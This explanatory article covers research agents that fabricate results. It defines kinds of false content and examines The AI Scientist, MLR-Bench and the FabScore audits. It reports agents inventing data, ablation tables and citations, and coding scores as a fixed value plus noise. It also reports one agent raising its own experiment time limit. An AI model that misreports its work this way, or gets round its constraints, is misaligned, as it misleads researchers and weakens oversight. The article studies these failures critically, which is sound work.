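# Automated research agents that fabricate data, results or citations

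## What research agents do, and what counts as fabrication

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps with little human direction, using tools to run code or search the web, for example. Since about 2024, developers have combined such agents into systems that turn a topic into a finished scientific paper. These papers have the usual tables, error bars and reference lists, but some report experiments that never took place, present data that do not exist, or cite articles that nobody wrote. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared 144 papers written largely or wholly by AI systems with the accompanying code, and found that 21.2% of the individual claims conflicted with the code or its output.

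Most of the evidence for fabrication shows only that a paper doesn't match its artifacts, which are the code, data files, result files and run logs (machine records of what an agent did and what its code printed) behind it. The word "fabrication" also suggests that the agent meant to mislead someone, which takes separate evidence to show.

### Kinds of system

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines a research agent as a system that chooses its own next action within at least one stage of a project. This excludes a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time while a person directs every step.

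An AI scientist system takes a research project from an idea through experiments to a finished paper. A current example is ScientistTwo, from Google Cloud AI Research. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it 107 research problems from published machine-learning papers, and it improved on the published method in 86. Some of these systems also work as assistants, such as the one described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026), which can run alone or alongside a human researcher.

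Deep-research tools search the web or the literature and write a long report with citations. OpenAI's user guide, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, describes how a person states the outcome they want, edits a proposed plan, and receives a report with source links and a history of the search. Readers have to follow the links to check the report.

Other developers aim for volume. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, ran a pipeline for 417 hours and produced 166 complete papers on AI topics, at about $1,120 each. They posted every paper on a public page, including the weak ones, and kept the artifacts.

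### How the underlying models learn

All of these systems rely on a large language model, which developers train in two broad steps. The first is next-word prediction, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be a fragment of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6.

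Training on an enormous quantity of text produces a model that writes fluently. In scientific papers, a number nearly always follows the words "our method reached an accuracy of", so the model learns to put a number there and roughly which numbers look right. The training penalty doesn't depend on whether the number came from an experiment.

The second step is reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. The model makes complete attempts at a task, and each attempt is scored by a human rater, another model that imitates human raters, or a program that checks the answer. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a deep-research agent this way. Their agent searches, reads the results and searches again until it settles on an answer, and a single attempt often takes hundreds of searches. Each training question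 is paired with a verifier that scores the outcome.

A reward can only reflect what the scorer sees. If the scorer sees only the final answer, an agent that guesses correctly earns the same score as one that finds the answer in a document.

### The stages of a project

Developers divide the research process differently, but most complete systems go through the same eight stages in some form. The idea stage turns a topic or problem into a hypothesis that code can test. Tang and colleagues gave FARS nine starting topics and let it explore, and 94 of the 166 papers fell outside those topics. Literature search runs alongside the idea stage and uses the topic to produce a set of earlier papers, summaries and a list of gaps, which shape the hypothesis and later fill the reference list. In FARS, an evaluating agent accepts each proposal, rejects it or sends it back. After repeated failures, the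 system proceeds with its best draft.

At the data stage, the agent obtains the datasets that the accepted proposal calls for. At the coding stage, it uses the proposal and data to write programs, usually one for the new method and one for a baseline, an existing method used for comparison. FARS adds a planning step here that turns the proposal into an ordered list of small tasks. The step is needed, according to Tang and colleagues, because models tend to try to do everything in a single pass on long projects and often declare a task complete after a shallow attempt.

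The agent then runs the programs and passes the result files and run logs to the next stage. ScientistTwo saves computing time by first trying each idea on part of the test data. A critic agent compares the result with the baseline and labels the idea bad, good, or worth more engineering, and only good ideas go on to the full test.

Selection means choosing, from everything the experiments produced, what will appear in the paper. Every research project has to do this, human or automated. ScientistTwo makes it an explicit step. The system tries new and revised ideas in rounds until enough of them succeed or the rounds run out, and then a selector agent picks the best. This isn't improper, but such a search will sometimes produce a good result by luck, so readers need to know how many attempts were made to judge how impressive the result is.

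The writing stage turns the selected results, the plan and the literature notes into a manuscript. FARS uses one agent to link each central claim to its supporting experiment and another to draft the prose. The hypothesis can also be written at this stage, after the results are known. Penn State reports on researchers who already had statistical results for 95 financial signals. They told Claude Opus 4.1 to write four papers about each signal, 380 in total, each with a different hypothesis to explain the same results.

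The last stage is automated review, which produces a score and a list of criticisms for the manuscript. The reviewer is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades work against written criteria. The AI Scientist, the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), ends its workflow with this review. In ScientistTwo, a project with a poor score goes back for more experiments.

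Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, warn that errors from early stages can grow and become harder to see as they pass downstream. Suppose an agent cannot find a dataset and generates random numbers instead. If the code runs properly on those numbers and the paper reports the output accurately, a reviewer who reads only the paper will find no inconsistency.

### Five kinds of false content

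An invented study will help distinguish the terms. An agent has to find out whether cutting silences out of recordings improves a program that identifies birds by their song. The agent has 2,000 recordings, all from one Norwegian forest. It trains the program five times on untrimmed recordings and five times on trimmed ones, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) within each set. It then measures accuracy on test recordings that were not used in training.

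| Seed | Test accuracy without trimming | Test accuracy with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 83.9% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 80.1% |
| Mean | 81.0% | 81.1% |

The record also shows that the program with trimming averaged 94.2% on the recordings it trained on, and that the agent opened only one article during its literature search. That article was a study of how wind noise lowers accuracy and did not cover silences. To report the results honestly, the agent would have to say that trimming made no visible difference, since a gain of 0.1 points is far smaller than the difference between runs.

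In its paper, the agent reports that trimming also worked on 500 recordings from Kenya, with an accuracy of 79.3%. The files contain no Kenyan recordings and the log contains no such run. This is **fabrication**, which means reporting data, experiments or results that the artifacts do not support, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

It also gives the test accuracy with trimming as 94.2%. The code produced that number, but for the training recordings. **Misattribution** means reporting a number that the code produced, but for the wrong experiment, metric or run. It is hard to catch because searching the files for "94.2" will turn up the number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an examination of nine research agents, traced most of the agents' unsupported numbers to this kind of mix-up rather than to values without any source.

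The abstract reports that trimming raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.9%. Both numbers are real and correctly labelled, but they come from seed 3, and the agent leaves out the other four seeds. This is **p-hacking**, which means trying many analyses or runs and reporting only those that look good, without saying so. (The name comes from the p-value, a statistic that researchers can push below the usual threshold by the same method.) If the agent had written "in the best of five seeds", the result would be weak evidence but not p-hacking. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines two AI scientist systems for four faults, including this sort of after-the-fact selection.

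The reference list includes a 2023 article on silence trimming, attributed to a real journal that never published it. A **nonexistent citation** is a reference to a work or web address that does not exist. A badly formatted reference to a real work does not count. In the audit of biomedical papers reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the researchers separated invented papers from real ones cited with, for example, an abbreviated title.

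Finally, the agent cites the wind-noise article as proof that trimming silences helps. This is an **unsupported citation**, a reference to a real source that does not contain the claim. A link checker will pass it because the source exists. The integrity audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) checks for a similar problem, a real DOI (the permanent identifier of an article) paired with a made-up description.

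Researchers define these terms differently. Chen, Zhao and colleagues would classify the 94.2% as "result fabrication" because their category includes any reported value that conflicts with the logs. Two studies may therefore give different fabrication rates for the same set of papers. A missing record is a different problem. If the agent had deleted its log and data, a reader could not confirm the Kenyan result, but that alone would not show it was false. The automatic checker in *Beyond fabrication* failed to certify many claims, most of which turned out to be traceable.

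### Error, unfaithful reporting and deception

Take the Kenyan sentence again, keep its wording fixed, and vary the history behind it.

In one version of events, the script fails to download the Kenyan recordings, gives no warning, and loads a leftover file of Norwegian ones instead. It prints "Kenya: 79.3", and the agent copies the number into the paper. This is an error, because the agent's statement is false due to a fault in the work that the agent had no sign of.

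In another case, the download fails visibly, and the agent types 79.3 into the results file as a placeholder so that the rest of the script can run. Many steps later, it builds the paper from that file without mentioning the placeholder. This is unfaithful reporting, because the paper describes something other than what the agent did. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in AI scientist systems, similarly counts swapping one analysis program for another as fabrication if the report claims that the agent followed the original procedure.

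In a third history, just before drafting the results, the agent writes in its reasoning that the Kenyan recordings never arrived, that reviewers will expect a second test site, and that 79.3% would look believable. Only this history involves deception, which means causing a false belief when the agent's reasoning or record shows that it had the true information. This definition requires evidence about what information the agent had when it wrote the sentence, but it doesn't require guilt or any inner life.

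An auditor with the paper and the code can learn a lot about the first two histories, because a wrong file being loaded or a typed-in number is visible in the code. To tell an agent that lost track of a placeholder from one that expected nobody to check, the auditor also needs the run log, and preferably the agent's reasoning. Even the log can mislead, since a fact that appears early in a long run may no longer be in the text the model is working from at the end. Where several agents divide the work, as in FARS, the one that drafts the paper may never have seen the failed download.

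This limits what the existing measurements can establish. Chen, Zhao and colleagues judge claims by the mismatch alone, and their largest category, "experiment fabrication", contains 1,174 claims. They attribute 24.0% of these to a formula or metric that the agent coded incorrectly and another 3.5% to ordinary bugs. In a further 44.6%, simulated or typed-in values replaced part of the experiment, which is much more troubling but still does not amount to deception. The records that might settle the matter are often missing. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 had publicly released code, but only 9 had publicly released random seeds or execution traces.

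### The human definition of misconduct

For human researchers, the intent behind a false result matters a great deal. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the US health department's rule for research with Public Health Service support, gives a standard definition. Under it, misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but "does not include honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024).

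A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*. According to Mondaq, under the HHS rule acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, acting knowingly means being aware of it, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

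A graduate student whose script loaded the wrong file would have made an honest error, which is not misconduct. A student who forgot to replace a placeholder might face an inquiry for recklessness, and one who made up the number certainly should face an inquiry. An audit of an agent's work that compares only the paper and the code may count all three as fabrication. So a fabrication rate of 21.2% among AI-written papers is not a misconduct rate, and comparing it with figures for human fraud would be a mistake.

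The looser standard still has a reason behind it. Reviewers of human work normally assume good faith, but Tang and colleagues held that this assumption fails for AI-generated papers. They therefore gave their reviewers the code, logs and raw output and required them to check for eight kinds of integrity failure. These include invented citations and results, as well as mathematical errors and badly designed experiments, which reviewers would usually treat as honest mistakes in a person's work. The distinction hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether trimming silences helps to identify birds, because the Kenyan result is worthless in all three histories.

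Recklessness is perhaps the part of the rule for human researchers that carries over best to research agents, and it applies to the people who use them. A researcher who knows that these systems invent results and submits an agent's paper without opening the log is indifferent to a known risk.

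## The AI Scientist: edited time limits and unsupported results

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, which it had built with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The system became best known for trying to give itself more time to run an experiment. Its developers published its code, many of its papers and a list of its faults, which include inventing results.

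### How the system worked

A person first supplies a template, which is a folder with a small working experiment, a plotting script and a blank conference paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used three templates. One trains a small language model on texts such as the works of Shakespeare. Another trains diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into data. The third studies grokking, a sudden jump in a network's accuracy on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples.

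The language model proposes ways to change the experiment, then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that resemble published work. For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider, which uses the same language model, plans up to five runs and edits a file named experiment.py. A separate program, the harness, runs the edited file and returns the results. If the run crashes or takes longer than 7,200 seconds (two hours), Aider receives an error message and can try again, up to four times. After each run, the model writes notes in the style of a lab journal and plans the next run.

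Aider uses those notes and the plots to write the paper section by section, and is instructed to use only real results and citations. An automated reviewer based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then reads the text and scores it. The developers tried four language models, estimated the cost at roughly $10 to $15 per paper, and judged the papers from Claude Sonnet 3.5 the best.

The developers therefore expected the model to rewrite experiment.py freely, while the harness was their own code and not part of the model's task. Much of the later argument depends on whether the model changed experiment.py or the harness.

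### Runaway scripts and a longer time limit

In one run, the model added a command to the experiment file that made the file start itself again, and each copy launched another until a person stepped in. In another run, it saved a checkpoint (a copy of the network's current state) after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Lu and colleagues report that "in some cases" the model responded to an overlong experiment by trying to extend the time limit when it could have made the program faster. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, that one of these edits raised the limit from two hours to four. Two of the system's developers are among the collection's co-authors.

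Lu and colleagues described all this as a problem of safe code execution. They had run the system with "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that its programs were barely isolated from the rest of the computer, and they advised other users to isolate it and restrict its storage and internet access. They had also forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and they saw it as a benefit that the system had found and fixed this error in every run that produced a paper.

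The company's announcement was worded more loosely. Under the heading "Bloopers", Sakana AI wrote that the system had tried to "modify its own code" and had launched "its own execution script". Ars Technica's news report, as quoted by Slashdot, began by describing a system "unexpectedly modifying its own code" to get more time. *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from the information-standards body NISO, quoted a version of the report that same month in which the system was "attempting to modify its own experiment code". NISO's quoted wording is much less dramatic and closer to what Lu and colleagues had reported.

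### The dispute over "its own code"

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reacted with alarm and presented the incidents as a toy example of instrumental convergence. This is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as computing power, because those things help with almost any goal. Mowshowitz argued that the system had sought more computing time, storage and copies of itself just to write a science paper. He agreed that the example was harmless and thought that this made it a useful warning.

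The LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist read the released code and disagreed with nearly all of this. The screenshot of the time-limit edit shows a change to experiment.py, the file the model was told to edit. The harness is in a different file, which the model apparently cannot change in the released version. On this account, the phrase "its own code" is wrong if it means the code that runs The AI Scientist.

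The commenter also found nothing in the released prompts that prohibited changing the time limit. The experiment prompt in Lu and colleagues' appendix gives the idea, the number of runs allowed, the baseline results and the command for starting a run, but contains nothing about time.

That prompt may also explain the self-starting script. It includes the statement that "we will run the command" after each change, followed by "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The developers meant that the edited file had to work with the command. A model could easily think the edit should contain the command, and a file that contains the command to run itself will keep starting itself indefinitely. nostalgebraist saw the checkpoints only as waste. Saving the network after every update did not help the experiment, so it is a poor example of an agent acquiring useful resources.

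This argument is strong about where the edit was made, because the edited lines use a variable name that also appears in the timing code of the released templates but not in the harness. The history of the edited code is less certain. The screenshots match none of the released logs, and no released template has a time limit at that spot, so the edit was probably made to an earlier version of the code. That version might have contained an instruction not to change the limit. Nostalgebraist acknowledged that there was no way to know.

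Even without a rule, the model had information that a time limit existed and that its run had hit it. Another commenter transcribed the text in the screenshots, which includes "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds" and a proposal to "increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". A careful human assistant would probably have asked whether the limit was there for a reason. The commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by raising its timeout, and thought misunderstanding was a better explanation than deception, but still concerning.

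Mowshowitz's reading assumes that the model treated running time as a resource and the limit as a restriction to get around. The edits don't establish this, because a model that treats every error message as a bug to remove would make exactly the same edit. The missing results folder also stopped the run until the model changed the code. The developers welcomed that repair and objected to the change to the time limit, but the released prompt gave the model no way to tell the two apart. Mowshowitz himself noted that much depends on how well the system understood what it was trying to do. His reading does show a practical problem for oversight, which is that a time limit does little to constrain a model when it is written as an ordinary number in a file the model may edit.

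There is also no evidence of an escape. In Dharna and colleagues, in an account titled "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", the developers recall a "controlled sandbox" and "sneaky ways" of running code for longer. This is hard to reconcile with the minimal sandboxing described in their 2024 paper. The 2024 description is probably more reliable, because they wrote it nearer the time and specifically to warn users about the risk.

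None of these incidents is fabrication, because the model made its edits openly in the code and wrote down its reason, and neither of the developers' accounts describes a paper that concealed a longer run. If a new method trains for four hours and the baseline for two, the new method may look better only because it trained longer, and a paper that left this out would mislead its readers. Lu and colleagues did write that the system had difficulty controlling for running time and network size, and that it often reached deceptive or inaccurate conclusions as a result.

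### Errors in a showcase manuscript

Lu and colleagues chose one manuscript to examine closely, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which the system had written using Claude Sonnet 3.5. It proposes splitting a diffusion model's network into two branches, one for overall structure and one for local detail. The model learns to draw simple shapes out of points, including a dinosaur.

The developers compared the main results table with the run logs and found that every number matched and was correctly rounded. Other parts of the paper were unsupported. The paper listed V100 graphics processors as the hardware for the experiments, which actually ran on H100s, a newer type. The model had no information about the hardware and guessed it, along with the version of the software library. Machine-learning papers usually name their hardware, so next-word prediction tends to fill in that sort of detail.

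The paper also reported a worse result as a better one. It measured success by KL divergence, which here estimates how much the generated points differ from the real ones, so lower is better. On the dinosaur, the figure fell from 0.989 to 0.862, and the paper correctly called this a 12.8% reduction. On another shape, "moons", it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper described this as a "3.3% improvement".

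Both figures for the moons dataset are genuine and come from the right experiment. Only the word "improvement" is false, and an attentive reader can notice that without opening the logs. Lu and colleagues attributed the error to the system's habit of giving negative results a positive spin. They also reported that the system struggles to compare two numbers, so it may have been a plain mistake, and one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

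A third fault was visible only in the code. The program expands each point from two numbers to four before passing it to the detail branch, but the branch uses only the first two, so it never works with the enlarged input that is the method's rationale. The method improved the results on some shapes, but perhaps not for the reason given in the paper. The automated review included a request for more explanation of this step but did not identify the error, and its list of weaknesses included neither the hardware nor the moons result. The review's overall score was 5, with a recommendation to reject the paper, mainly because of thin theory, heavy computing requirements and simple datasets.

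Some fabrications were more serious. An early version of the writing prompt told the model always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. Because the prompt required ablation results even when the system had not run any ablations, the system sometimes made up an entire table of them. The developers report that they solved this by telling the model to include only results it had directly observed, although it still frequently invented other details, such as the hardware used. A paper on grokking also contained an invented plot.

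Other papers could have misled readers even if they matched their logs. Some of the language-model experiments accidentally gave the network part of the text it was supposed to predict, which made its predictions look better than they were. In other cases the system changed the metric but compared the new score with a baseline measured the old way. Lu and colleagues advised against taking the scientific content of any paper at face value, and suggested treating the papers as hints for people to follow up.

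### An independent evaluation

The developers made these observations themselves, on topics and templates they chose. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the released system on a subject from their own field, reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. A third-year computer science student set up the system and wrote the template, which trained a simple recommendation method on 100,000 film ratings. The team chose GPT-4o as the language model and supplied two starting ideas, and the system added ten more.

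The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small groups of examples, and Beel and colleagues had supplied the two starting ideas knowing that neither was new. They blame the literature check, which matched keywords against search results and did little to compare the ideas themselves.

Five of the twelve experiments (42%) never ran successfully, because Aider could not fix its coding errors and often cycled through flawed versions of the same program. The developers reported similar figures. Across their three templates, only 69 of the 136 GPT-4o ideas that passed the novelty check got through their experiments. A failed run wastes money, but it is easy to notice and produced no paper in this evaluation, so the experiments that could mislead someone are the seven that did run.

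The clearest case concerned cross-validation, a standard way of estimating how well a program will do on new data. In the usual *k*-fold form, a researcher divides the data into *k* parts and trains the program *k* times, each time holding back a different part for testing. One of the starting ideas was "*e*-fold" cross-validation, which saves energy by choosing a smaller number of rounds, *e*, as it runs. The system's plan was to test *e* = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept *e* at 2 throughout and did not rerun the *k*-fold baseline for comparison. The results made *e*-fold look superior, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method, by design, can save energy but cannot outperform the full procedure.

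All seven completed experiments led to manuscripts, and four (57%) contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers, including wrong settings and performance figures. Another weakness was overclaiming. One paper presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had dropped from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up and there was no test of whether the one-second difference was meaningful. Some faults were more obvious, such as a section containing only the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

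The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It fairly criticized their reliance on a single small dataset, but it did not notice the flawed experimental results or the missing sections. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers by human authors, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine and approved one that the human reviewers had turned down. Because it rejects nearly everything, its rejection of a paper is little evidence that the paper contains invented numbers.

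Beel and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset, one research area and one template. Seven papers are also too few for a precise rate, since a standard 95% interval around 57% runs from about 25% to 84%. The count combines invented numbers with merely incorrect ones, so it cannot give a rate for fabrication alone. It does confirm that unsupported numbers were not rare in this version of the system, at least with GPT-4o. The papers cost about $6 each and took about three and a half hours of human work, and Beel and colleagues thought that an instructor who didn't check the code might accept one as undergraduate coursework.

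### The second version and the *Nature* paper

The second version writes its own starting code instead of using the human-written template. It explores many variants of an experiment in a branching search, carrying the best one from each stage into the next. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), Sakana AI announced that a paper by this version had passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Nature* published the full account in March 2026 as *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

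With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the 43 manuscripts that the workshop reviewed. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for likely acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two did not score high enough. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team's own reviewers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

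The selection beforehand matters more than the scores when judging unsupported results. People had filtered the system's output at every stage, and one of their criteria for the final three papers was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. Nobody altered the text of the papers, but people had already made the check that caught so many faults in the first version. The successful paper also reported a negative result, which this workshop wanted, so the system had less occasion to present a failure as an improvement. Because the three papers were hand-picked, they can show what the system is capable of at its best but not how often an unfiltered paper would contain false claims.

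The *Nature* paper also presents a graph in which paper quality rises steadily with newer language models. The scores come from an updated automated reviewer that assesses the manuscript, so a better score could reflect fewer false claims or better writing around them. Among conference papers from 2025, this reviewer recommended accepting 52% of those the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%, from an earlier experiment at another conference. The reviewer that Beel and colleagues tested had instead erred toward rejecting papers.

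The developers still list the earlier faults, including incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in running experiments and "many types of hallucinations, such as inaccurate citations". Sakana AI also mentioned inaccurate citations when it announced the publication. The developers expect better models to remove many of the system's weaknesses, but they are less confident about hallucination, which has proved surprisingly difficult to solve. If it persists, people would not be able to reliably trust the output of such systems.

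## Invented data and experiments that were never run

Under its early writing prompt, The AI Scientist made up ablation tables with no experiment behind them. Language models sometimes also claim, within a single answer, to have run a calculation that they never ran. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), researchers searched models' stored answers for statements that a computer had carried out a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers. After a first screening, two experts in the field confirmed that in ten of them the model presented a run as fact when none had taken place. The search matched only certain phrases, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

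Research agents can run code, so their invented results often leave more evidence behind. In many cases the agent ran a program that printed the number in the paper, but the program did not carry out the experiment the paper describes.

### From a missing dataset to a finished paper

The problem can begin with the plan, since an AI scientist system chooses a hypothesis, a dataset and a method before it tries to build anything. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked six language models for research ideas on 201 topics from machine-learning workshops. LLM judges gave the ideas average scores of 8.4 to 8.7 out of 10 for significance, but only about 6.7 to 7.1 for feasibility. The agents could not test beforehand whether an idea was practical, and Chen, Xiong and colleagues consider this the core limitation.

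The coding agent then has to carry out the plan. If the dataset won't download, a software library won't install, or the method is too complicated for the agent, it can stop and report the problem, or it can write a substitute, such as a function that produces random numbers in the same format as the missing data or a line that sets the accuracy to a fixed value. Programmers often use stand-ins like these to test one part of a program before the rest is ready, and the stand-ins do no harm if someone replaces them later.

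With the substitute in place, the program finishes with exit code 0, the standard signal that it ended without an error. It also writes a results file, where a randomly generated number looks exactly like a measured one. In MLR-Agent, the system that Chen, Xiong and colleagues built for their tests, the writing model then works from the idea, the proposal and the experimental results. The proposal still describes the real dataset and the complete method, so unless the results come with a clear warning, a model that combines the two will describe an experiment that never took place.

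One such paper was submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the main authors. In a section on real datasets, it reported a 15–30% improvement in F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, over existing methods for finding anomalies in networks that change over time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found no such comparison in the code. The scores for "Our Method" were typed in as a list starting with 0.85, and a comment read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data". Simulated data are a normal research tool when disclosed, but the paper did not disclose them.

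### Execution logs from MLR-Bench

Chen, Xiong and colleagues kept the agents' logs, so they could trace the substitution as it happened. They chose ten of their topics, each with an idea and a proposal, and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten projects, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real run. Agents did this even when explicitly instructed not to make up results.

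In one case, a human reviewer became suspicious of a paper's unrealistic R² scores, which measure how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for. An LLM judge that also had the code found that the results were invalid. The log showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. The agent often made such substitutions after a crash or when software was missing. The researchers suspect that it had learned to favour output that looks complete.

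Three language models took the same ten topics from idea to finished paper. LLM judges gave the papers an average of about 7.6 out of 10 for clarity but 3.7 for soundness. Human reviewers rated soundness slightly higher, at 4.4.

Ten hand-picked projects cannot give a precise rate. A standard 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten is 49% to 94%, and the count relies on LLM judges that could disagree widely. For one set of ten papers, the average soundness score was 2.0 from the Gemini-based judge and 5.6 from the Claude-based judge.

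A second check is more convincing because human annotators verified what the judges had found. It covered papers on the same ten topics by MLR-Agent and by the second version of The AI Scientist, which used a different language model for its experiments. More than half of the papers from each system contained invented results, and more than half described methods that were not in the code, so the problem was not limited to Claude Code. But all of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the study is better evidence of how the substitution happens than of how often it happens now.

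### How FabScore checks a paper

Hui Chen and Bryan Hooi, who had both worked on MLR-Bench, later measured the problem on a larger scale with other colleagues. Their tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent to check a paper and its code in four stages.

The agent first lists every figure and every numerical result in the tables and the text of the results section, and treats each as one claim. It skips details of the set-up, such as hardware, and statements without numbers, so the V100 processors that The AI Scientist made up would not count as a claim. During static analysis, it checks the code, data files and saved logs for conflicts with the paper without running anything. If this does not settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. It then gives each claim one of six verdicts.

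| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the files or a new run support the claim | 50.0% | |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper's | 1.4% | Mock data in place of real data (64.6%) |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper's | 16.8% | Simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment (44.6%) |
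| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produces | 3.0% | Conflict with saved logs or files (85.9%) |
| No code files | Nothing in the files relates to the claim | 28.8%, including insufficient evidence | |
| Insufficient evidence | Related files exist but do not settle the claim | Included in the row above | |

The three fabrication verdicts add up to 21.2%, or 1,479 claims in 144 papers. A claim can be wrong in several ways, so FabScore follows the order of an experiment, giving data priority over procedure and procedure priority over results. If a paper reports an accuracy of 90% on real patient records, but the code uses random records and the log shows 70%, FabScore counts this once, as data fabrication. It put the anomaly-detection paper with the typed-in scores in the same category. The rule prevents double counting, but it means the figures for experiment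 and result fabrication are minimums.

The substitutions described above account for only part of the fabricated claims. About 64 of these claims rest on mock data and about 524 on simulated or typed-in values, which together make up 40% of fabricated claims and 8.4% of all claims. The steps differ from the paper's description in 18.8% of experiment fabrications, and the dataset name is wrong or does not exist in 21.2% of data fabrications. An LLM judge assigned these reasons, so the shares are approximate.

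### A success rate made from random numbers

Another Agents4Science submission reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method called BiCA. The paper defined the success rate as the share of episodes, or complete attempts at a task, in which the system reaches its goal within a limited number of steps. For example, 171 successes in 200 episodes would give a rate of 85.5%.

The evaluation script did not count any successes. It started from a fixed value of 0.85 and added random noise from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

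score = 0.85 + noise

The positive and negative noise tends to cancel out, so the average of many scores will be close to 0.85. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* scores will typically differ from 0.85 by about σ/√*n*. If the reported ±4.5 is the standard deviation of the scores, σ is about 0.045. The average of ten scores will then typically be within about 1.4 percentage points of 85%, and the average of 100 scores within about half a point. This script would therefore be likely to produce a figure close to the reported 85.5%.

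The noise makes the result more believable. A score of exactly 85% in every run would look odd, but small differences look like ordinary variation. Extra runs would make the estimate seem more precise. If the script also gave a rival method a base value of 0.70, a statistical test on enough runs would find a clear difference between the two methods, but only because their base values differ. Deleting BiCA altogether would not change its reported success rate.

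Rerunning the code would not reveal the problem, because a new run would again give roughly 85%. A checker has to read the evaluation script and compare it with the paper's definition of success. Chen, Zhao and colleagues classify the claim as experiment fabrication because the script never carries out the evaluation described in the paper.

### Differences between sources

The 144 papers came from three fully automated systems and from Agents4Science. Chen, Zhao and colleagues included all 27 accepted Agents4Science papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones. The table combines the three kinds of fabrication.

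| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
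| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The overall rate of 21.2% depends heavily on this mix of papers. About half of the fabricated claims came from the 27 rejected submissions, and a sample with more FARS papers would have had a much lower rate.

Some of the differences fit the idea that agents invent materials they lack. The AI Scientist's users supply it with fixed datasets and working code, and it had no data fabrications. MLR-Agent has to find or build everything itself, and it produced about 72 of the 99 data fabrications despite making the fewest claims of any source.

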